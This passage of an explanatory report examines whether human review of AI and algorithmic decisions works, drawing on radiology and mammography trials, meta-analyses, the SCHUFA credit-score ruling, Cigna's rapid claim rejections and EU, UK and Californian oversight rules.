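Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol developed this idea into a proposal for hospitals in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarizes. In the "AI-first" model, AI prepares the material, for example by extracting clinical context from health records, and a radiologist then interprets the scan. In the "doctor-first" model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. The third model is case allocation, in which AI could, for example, clear normal scans and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

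A hospital could switch between the models. It might use AI first for overnight X-rays in a trauma centre, and put the doctor first when training young radiologists.

The experiment supports case allocation most directly, though it gives little reason to send a patient to both a radiologist and the AI. The other two models give the radiologist and the AI different tasks, so the radiologist no longer has to reconcile two answers to the same question. We don't yet know whether that improves diagnosis, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. Swedish breast screening has already tested one form of allocation, in which an AI score determines the number of human readers.

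### Do people and AI do better together elsewhere?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known evidence on this, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size compares people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The average was g = −0.23, so the combination performed about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two. It outperformed people alone by g = 0.64. AI therefore helped the people who used it on average, but an organization that cared only about performance would have done better to use whichever performed better alone.

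On average, people and AI together did better than people alone where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

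The type of task mattered as well. Combinations showed a loss on tasks where people choose between given options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain on tasks where they create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Both findings point to a loss for X-ray reading, where radiologists choose between given options and the AI system outperforms most of them.

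Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover newer studies, all on generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data, and the researchers made small checks. The October 2026 results include 420 papers and overlap little with the earlier set, but they show the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experimenters tested the AI on its own. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the work, which fits the proposal for separate roles, though these studies may also have differed in other ways.

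Radiologists in a working hospital may behave differently from those in an experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. If under-reliance was the problem at the start, it shrank with use. But the study has no independent record of which patients had clots, so it can't show whether the radiologists learned that the AI was usually right or developed automation bias. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same. Some radiologists also differed greatly from the average and still rejected about half of the flags after years of use.

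### Feedback, explanations and deciding first

People may combine evidence badly because they have had no chance to learn, in which case the pessimistic results reflect the design of the experiments more than the limits of people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument from a reanalysis of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included any conditions with such feedback. Average results were slightly positive with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly negative without it (g = −0.17), but neither is clearly different from zero.

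The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its output. Explanations were associated with gains when people got feedback (g = 0.30) and with losses when they did not (g = −0.31). The estimated gain is based on only 24 effect sizes, and none of the experimenters compared the same task with and without feedback, so feedback looks promising but is not yet an established remedy.

Feedback is also hard to provide where it seems most useful. Radiologists can't learn from the correct answer if no test reveals it, and asking a panel of five experts to read every X-ray would defeat the purpose of using AI. A hospital could use a panel for a sample of training cases. Martin's results suggest that such training might aim to bring radiologists' confidence closer to their accuracy, since among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more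 from AI.

Explanations without feedback have little effect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments in which some people got AI advice with an explanation and others got the advice alone. The explanation improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and could be due to chance. The type of explanation made no clear difference, whether it listed the facts behind a prediction, showed similar cases, or described what would have changed the result. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI in studies with explanations, but that analysis compared different experiments, so Haag's comparison is more direct.

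In principle, an explanation could help when the AI and the radiologist rely on the same evidence. If the AI marks the shadow that led to its 30% prediction, the radiologist can see that they have already considered it. But they would still have to conclude that the prediction adds little, even though its agreement with their own reading feels like confirmation.

Another suggestion is that people should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This helps against automation bias by protecting their judgement from the AI's influence, but the radiologists made different errors. The estimates of both errors come partly from the 35 radiologists who read every patient without AI first, and so had already given their own probability. A radiologist who has written down 30% still doesn't know how much new information the AI's 30% adds, and may become more attached to their own figure. The experiment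 didn't compare this order with the reverse for the same patients, so it can't rule out a small benefit.

Having radiologists decide before they see the AI's prediction also gives the organization two separate judgements that a formula can combine. The combined score of 0.88 came from such a formula, with weights estimated from past cases instead of chosen by the radiologist. A hospital could let the formula produce the final probability and have radiologists supply only their own reading. This would depend on radiologists answering honestly, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether they still would if they knew a formula would adjust their answers.

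## Breast screening in Sweden: using an AI score to set the number of human readers

The chest X-ray experiment gave the most support to case allocation. A trial in Sweden tested a cautious version of it in more than 100,000 women. A radiologist still read every image, and an AI score determined whether a second radiologist read it too.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). If either suspects cancer, the programme usually holds a consensus discussion before it recalls the woman for more tests, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026). The second reading finds few additional cancers because few of the women have cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than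 single reading. At that rate, a second radiologist reads about 2,300 examinations to find one more cancer, which takes about 45 hours at 50 examinations an hour. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### The procedure

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After staff had taken the images, software assigned each woman at random to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, which worked as follows:

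1. An AI system called Transpara gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Each score covers roughly a tenth of all examinations.
2. One radiologist reads the examination if the score is 1 to 9, and two read it if the score is 10. If the software fails to produce a score, two radiologists read it.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start, but first reads the image without any marks. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then switches on marks that highlight suspicious spots.
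4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her, or refers the case to a meeting at which two radiologists decide together.

The AI score is a prediction, but for roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, the procedure also recommends that radiologists recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in this group.

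### Where the readings go in 1,000 examinations

Lång and colleagues published the scores of the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Scaled down to 1,000 examinations and rounded, they give this picture:

| AI score | Examinations | Readings under double reading | Readings with AI | Cancers found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 762 | 1,524 | 762 | 0.15 |
| 8–9 | 159 | 318 | 159 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 72 | 144 | 144 | 5.2 |
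| No score | 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Consensus meetings add about 75 readings with or without AI, bringing the totals to about 2,075 without it and 1,155 with it. This difference is the trial's 44% reduction in reading work.

Examinations with a score of 10 get no more readings than before, but their share of all readings roughly doubles, from 7% to 13%, because the other examinations get fewer. Most of the remaining readings still find very few cancers. Radiologists read about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer they found, compared with 14 at a score of 10.

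The value of a second reading at a given score depends on how many cancers one radiologist would miss at that score. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, the same version of the AI system gave 87–90% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, but only 45% of those found between screening rounds. If the 45% figure also holds for cancers that only a second reader would catch, finding one more cancer would take about 360 second readings at a score of 10 and about 3,800 at lower scores. A programme with more radiologists could still lower the threshold for a second reading to 8, which would add 159 readings per 1,000 examinations.

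### Why the trial waited for interval cancers

The number of cancers found at screening is a weak measure of safety. It doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists missed, and it rises with overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm.

Missed cancers tend to show up later, for example when a woman notices a lump. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so they are the failures that matter most to patients.

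An interval cancer doesn't prove that a radiologist made a mistake. In retrospective studies, only about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, and some of the others may not have existed yet. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers that no reader could have seen, so their interval cancer rates can still be compared. Sweden's cancer registry covers the women whom radiologists cleared as well as those they recalled, so the trial also avoids the problem of missing outcomes that arises with refused borrowers and detained defendants.

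*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the follow-up results. The table combines them with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues and the raw numbers in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which contains the journal's press text.

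| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared.

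### What "non-inferior" means here

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. In MASAI, the margin was 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.2, so AI-supported reading passed the test. The result makes an increase of more than about 0.3 interval cancers per 1,000 women unlikely.

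The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The press text nevertheless presents a 12% reduction as a finding. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, calls the same reduction nonsignificant.

The margin is a value judgement, like the bank's cut-off. Lång and colleagues explain that they chose it by considering both reading work and interval cancers. With a margin of 15%, the same data would have failed the test. The trial was also barely large enough. AI-supported reading passed because its group had a somewhat lower rate of interval cancers than the double-reading group. If the two rates had been identical, a confidence interval of the same relative width would have reached about 1.34, and AI-supported reading would have failed despite being exactly as safe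 as double reading.

### Seventy-six more cancers

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Counting both kinds, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355, a difference of 65. Random assignment should have produced about as many cancers in each group. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the rest must be cancers that, without AI, would have been found after the two years or not at all.

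The types of cancer found suggest that much of the gain is useful early detection. Hernström and colleagues count 58 more invasive cancers of 20 millimetres or less with AI support, and no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into the surrounding tissue). However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100, so some overdiagnosis remains possible. Overdiagnosis would also inflate sensitivity, since a harmless tumour counts as a cancer found. The next screening rounds should help settle this, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI support brought diagnoses forward.

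The trial can't show which part of the procedure raised detection. It was probably the scores, the marks or both, since removing second readings is unlikely to have helped. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score in order to bias them. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms at low scores, knowing that cancer was rare there, and to miss fewer cancers when the score was 10.

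Practice may also have helped the radiologists. AI support was associated with 20% more cancers found among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the system and learned from the test results of the women they recalled. Participants in the chest X-ray experiment got no such feedback.

### When the AI suggestion is wrong

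Using AI output to influence radiologists is risky because wrong outputs influence them too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 readers rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw each image alongside a rating said to come from an AI system. Readers chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested one was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers were correct about 20% of the time, and the most experienced less than half the time.

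Trust can also grow without another look at the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiologists in training could revise their assessments after seeing AI output. Those who changed a rating gave mixed reasons, including noticing a finding they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

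Lång and colleagues saw no harmful automation bias in MASAI, since false alarms did not increase. That is good evidence against one form of the bias, in which radiologists accept a wrong alarm. The other form, in which a low score reassures a radiologist who would otherwise have spotted a tumour, would show up as interval cancers. The overall number of interval cancers is reassuring, but better detection at high scores could hide missed tumours at low ones. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a related concern that sorting images by risk may shift radiologists' threshold for suspicion without their noticing.

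Radiologists read each image before they switched on the marks, which probably gave some protection against over-reliance, although they had already seen the score. They may also have been unusually cautious about the system, because none of them except the trial's leader learned the first results until enrolment had ended. Radiologists who now start using the system know that it did well, and Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself lead to over-reliance. A hospital that adopts the procedure should therefore keep counting interval cancers, preferably broken down by AI score.

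### One system, one country

All the readings took place at one unit in Malmö, where 16 mostly experienced radiologists used a single AI system and one make of mammography machine. The results might be worse with less experienced readers or different equipment. Sweden also recalls few women for further tests by international standards, and the trial did not record race or ethnicity.

Even a software update changes the scores that set the number of readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared the version from the trial with a newer one on Norwegian images. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score did not rise. The effect of the new scores on radiologists who see them is unknown. Repeating the trial for each version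 is impractical, since the final results came out more than four years after the first woman enrolled. The MASAI researchers plan to store the trial's mammograms to test later versions on images with known outcomes.

Despite these limits, an outcome trial is a strong way to justify less review. It measures the results of the whole arrangement, so the organization doesn't have to estimate how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce. Its precision depends mainly on the number of bad outcomes, and the Swedish trial needed more than 100,000 women to reach 175 interval cancers. A bank in which 5% of approved loans default would see about 175 defaults in 3,500 loans. It could randomly assign applications to one officer or two and compare the defaults, although it still wouldn't know whether the borrowers it refused would have repaid.

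### Images that no radiologist reads

MASAI had no group without human readers, and Gommers said in the press text that the trial does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. Its data do allow a rough estimate of what would happen if the AI system alone cleared every examination with a score of 1 to 7. Among the first 39,996 women, radiologists found 244 cancers, 6 of them (2.5%) in examinations with these scores. The same examinations led to 253 false alarms, 41% of the total. Clearing them automatically would have missed 6 cancers, spared up to 253 women a false alarm, and saved more than 30,000 readings. The number of missed cancers could be higher, because radiologists who knew the score was low may have overlooked others. Radiologists also recalled some women because of symptoms the women had reported, which software that reads only images could not take into account.

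A retrospective study from Norway, which analyzed 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, gives a similar figure. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, a commentary by Yao and Chae (2026), reports that if radiologists had read only the mammograms that the AI system rated as high risk, they would have had about 70% less to read and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

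Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested such a procedure in a working screening programme with 31,301 women. Under the plan in CenterWatch's trial registry entry, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, people would read only images with a Transpara score above 7. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this cut reading work by 63.6%. Detected cancers rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, probably because radiologists had AI support for the images they read. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven additional recalls for each additional cancer found.

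The Córdoba researchers applied both procedures to the same women. This allows a very precise comparison of the cancers each procedure found, but it rules out the test that MASAI used. If the AI system clears a woman and the standard readers find her cancer, she gets treatment and never becomes an interval case. An earlier Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower has the same problem. It found AI alone to be on par with two radiologists, as AuntMinnie reported in 2023. To learn whether AI alone can safely clear images, researchers would have to assign some women to a group in which no radiologist reads the low-risk images, then wait two years for any interval cancers to appear.

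England launched the next large trial in November 2026, with £10 million and plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every image, as 张 explains in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. If the trial succeeds, some images may need only one reader in future.

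## The SCHUFA credit score: when a recommendation counts in law as the decision

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, whatever the AI score. European data protection law restricts decisions that an organization makes by automated means alone, so having a person review each case can determine whether an arrangement is lawful. A German credit case was harder because one company calculated a score automatically and another refused a loan because of it. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) had to rule on whether the score itself was a decision.

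### The refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. As the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) explains, SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to estimate, for example, how likely the person is to repay a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

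OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. After it rejected her complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023, in Case C-634/21. The case was the Court's first chance to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

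Article 22(1) gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The CJEU reads this right as a prohibition, so an organization can violate it even if nobody objects. Article 22(2) makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorizes with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the organization to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) limits the use of sensitive data, such as health data, in these decisions.

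### From a probability to a decision

The Court's argument has five steps:

1. Article 22(1) applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
2. A probability can be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the article covers acts that affect people without changing their legal position. The CJEU therefore reads "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated creditworthiness score.
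3. SCHUFA produces the score by profiling, with no person involved.
4. The score has a significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".
5. SCHUFA therefore makes an automated decision when it produces the score, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court supports this reading with an argument about the article's purpose. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank could not give her one either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. OQ would have no way to find out what had counted against her, even though both companies had followed the law.

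The third and fourth steps concern different companies. The Court looks at whether SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and at whether the score mattered to the bank's decision. Article 22 therefore still covers SCHUFA if the bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, even when a loan officer conscientiously reads every file.

The judgment gives no figure for "draws strongly", but its reasoning suggests measuring the share of low-scoring applicants who are refused. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them with scores below its threshold. It refuses 97 of those, and it refuses 150 of the other 900 for reasons such as low income. An applicant with a low score then has a 97% chance of refusal, which is the figure that matches the Wiesbaden court's finding, even though low scores account for only 39% of the bank's refusals (97 out of 247). Staff in Allegheny County investigated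 only 61% of the calls that the tool labeled "mandatory", which would be hard to describe as "almost all cases".

### Objections to the judgment

According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA's main defence was that any harm to the applicant, OQ, came from the bank's independent decision, and the Court rejected this view. The defence has some merit, because SCHUFA supplied only a prediction. The bank chose the cut-off, so it could have approved OQ with the same score. But OQ was complaining about the data and weights behind the score, which the bank did not control. Applicants need to be able to challenge the prediction with SCHUFA and the cut-off with the bank.

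Another difficulty is that SCHUFA's legal position now depends on what its customers do. If one bank refuses 97% of applicants with low scores and another refuses 60%, the same calculation may be a prohibited decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank and ordinary information when it sends it to the second. SCHUFA can ask its customers how they use the scores, but a contract clause against relying on them heavily would not change what loan officers do.

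A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that the bank relies on the score. Its officers might have refused the same people without it, because people with low scores often have unpaid debts visible in the file. The fault in Allegheny County, which showed staff wrong scores, suggests a test. A bank could give its officers test files with altered scores. If they refused 97% of applicants with accurate low scores but only 30% of those with falsely low ones, they would be relying mostly on the file. The CJEU did not have to decide whether the bank relied on the score or merely agreed with it, because it took the Wiesbaden court's findings as given.

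A credit agency cannot easily rely on the contract and consent exceptions in Article 22(2), because the applicant wants a contract with the bank, not with SCHUFA, and each person would have to consent explicitly. The remaining exception is authorisation by national law. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German provision was enough, because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The law firm Michalsons notes that the CJEU sent this issue back to Wiesbaden. The CJEU added that a national law of this kind must include safeguards such as human intervention, and may not settle in advance how to balance the interests of the agency and the applicant.

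A more practical objection is that a bank trying to avoid Article 22 might have officers review every score and encourage them to depart from it, which can add more errors than it removes. Most of the bail judges discussed earlier who overrode their algorithm made matters worse. But the CJEU says Article 22 is meant to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination, and the safeguards in Article 22(3) provide a hearing for those who ask for one. A bank that can use the contract exception could automate its decisions and have its officers review only the refusals that applicants contest. If 50 of 1,000 refused applicants contest the result and each case takes 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 17 hours, compared with 333 hours for reviewing all the refusals.

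### What the applicant can find out

SCHUFA had refused to disclose how it weighted OQ's data. The CJEU ruled on that kind of refusal in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (27 February 2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

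Handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard, since few people could understand it. The Court suggested that an organization might instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. For the loan applicant in the first section, the bank might say that it would have estimated the risk at 9% instead of 12% if the applicant had been in their current job for three years instead of one. An applicant who has actually held the job for three years would then know to dispute the job length the bank used.

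According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. So a company can no longer refuse disclosure just by invoking secrecy, as SCHUFA tried to do.

These explanations help people who contest a decision, but they do little for a reviewer who sees the case before the decision is final. Explanations added little to people's accuracy in the experiments on AI advice. A reviewer also has to judge whether the input is correct and whether the model suits the case, which may require a phone call.

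### Article 22 in December 2026

Article 22 still has its original wording. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law listed in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal would have replaced the prohibition with a statement allowing automated decisions under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticized this change. By March 2026, a first draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped it, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

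A less visible change was still in a May 2026 draft, Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under the draft's preamble, people keep the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but an organization may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a lender that relies on the contract exception faces the argument that automation is not "necessary" when a loan officer could make the decision. The change would weaken that argument. It might also remove a reason for nominal review, because a lender that can lawfully let software decide has less need to put an officer's name on the file.

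The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text can start only once the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl reported that the Parliament's position was due in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The Parliament's draft report from June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee text had proposed, according to MLex (*Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

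### Three tests of human involvement

No person was involved in SCHUFA's calculation, so the CJEU did not have to decide how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities had written in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organization can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement, and that the reviewer's part must be more than "a token gesture".

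The UK put a similar idea into statute in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In California, the privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology define human involvement.

| | Operative words | What the reviewer must have or do | Consequence if nobody does this | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | "based solely on automated processing" | Have authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all relevant data | Prohibited unless an exception applies | May 2018 |
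| UK | "no meaningful human involvement" | Under the regulator's guidance on AI, take an active part, weigh the recommendation against other factors, and be able to go against it | Generally allowed with safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data | February 2026 |
| California | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Notice, access to information, and often a right to opt out | January 2027 for existing uses |

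The three tests require much the same kind of reviewer, but the consequences of not having one differ. A UK bank without meaningful review of its loan decisions must, among other things, tell applicants about the decision and let them contest it. A bank in the EU must first qualify for one of the three exceptions. The UK regulator's guidance in the table predates the new Act, which also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

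California's test differs most from the SCHUFA judgment. An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, and so could have included a score that officers follow closely. The final rules exclude such a score if the officer analyses it along with the other relevant information and has authority to decide differently. The CJEU looked at what happened to applicants with low scores. A careful officer who nearly always agrees with the score could therefore satisfy the Californian test, while the company that produced the score would still be making a decision under EU law.

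None of the three sets a minimum time per case or a minimum number of overrides. They concern how people use a system. The EU AI Act separately requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. A system called PxDx compared the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna did not cover. A company doctor then signed the rejections in batches. According to internal documents, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors said they did not open the patients' files.

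Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. The review took place after treatment, so according to Cigna it did not deny anyone care, and doctors' offices could appeal or resubmit a claim with the right code.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. The doctors could have reviewed few of them carefully, because two minutes on each of just 3,000 claims would have used up all 100 hours. ProPublica also reported that one doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month. At two minutes per claim, that would have taken 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

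On these figures, the process would probably fail all three tests, though none of them governs it directly. The GDPR does not cover an American insurer's treatment of American patients, and California's privacy law exempts much medical information. The EU guidelines, the UK guidance and the Californian rules all require the reviewer to consider the relevant information. The doctors were qualified and presumably had authority to approve a claim, but they did not have time to do this.

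Most of Cigna's reply concerns how much harm the rejections did, which matters for deciding how much review the claims needed. A doctor may have little to add when two codes plainly don't match, and Cigna could have called those rejections automatic and defended them with the system's error rate. But patients who sued Cigna say that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. If so, the director's signature mattered whether or not it made the results more accurate.

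The patients filed a proposed class action in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### What a reviewer needs in order to change a result

The legal tests list authority, competence and information side by side, and the Cigna figures add time. A reviewer needs all of them, because each is a step on the way to correcting an error. If c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, as before, then

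c = (share of files opened) × (share of errors the file reveals) × (share of those the reviewer recognizes) × (share of those the reviewer changes)

Time mostly determines the first factor, information the second, competence the third and authority the fourth. If the four shares are 50%, 80%, 80% and 90%, the reviewers correct 29% of the errors. If they have time to open only one file in a hundred, they correct about 0.6%. Even if better training enabled them to recognize every error that a file reveals, they would correct only 0.72%.

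The last factor can be low even when nobody forbids a change. For example, the experts recognized bad ratings of teaching videos but did not change their own.

An organization can check most of this before the system goes live. It can time the review of a sample of files, check what information the screen leaves out, and find out whether reviewers need a supervisor's signature to override a recommendation but not to accept it. It can only learn whether reviewers use their authority by observing what they do once the system is in use.

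### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

The override rate is the obvious figure to look at, but it mixes the quality of the review with the quality of the AI system. With e for the system's error rate and s for the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil,

override rate = ec + (1−e)s

Two invented banks, each with 1,000 applications, can have the same rate for opposite reasons:

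| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI system | 10 | 200 |
| Errors the officers correct | 8 | 8 |
| Correct outputs the officers spoil | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors among the 990 outputs the officers confirm | 2 | 192 |

Officers at Bank A catch 80% of the errors, while those at Bank B catch 4%. A manager who studied only the overrides could not tell the banks apart, because eight out of ten overrides are right at both. The banks differ in the outputs that their officers confirmed. If auditors rechecked a random 50 of those at each bank, they would expect about ten errors at Bank B and probably none at Bank A. They would have to check refused loans against the data and the bank's own policy.

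Similarly, under the UK regulator's guidance, decisions risk being treated as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement is therefore a reason to look for evidence of whether they did, such as notes on the file, time records or the results of planted errors. Planted errors provide that evidence quickly, because an officer who normally corrects 40% of errors would miss ten planted ones in a row only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006).

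A high override rate is no better proof, as the bail judges' frequent overrides of detention recommendations showed. If a bank required its officers to override 5% of recommendations, they would meet the quota, but those short of time would probably choose the files that were easiest to change.

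## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: oversight that the law requires to work

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system "effectively" while it is in use. This is stricter than a rule that only requires human involvement, which a bank could satisfy on paper by putting an officer's name on every file. The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, because the system's design determines what an overseer can see and do.

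The Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its duties to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems used for purposes the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring. The bank's scoring system would be high-risk. The European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to fall into this category, as Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

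### What an overseer must be able to do

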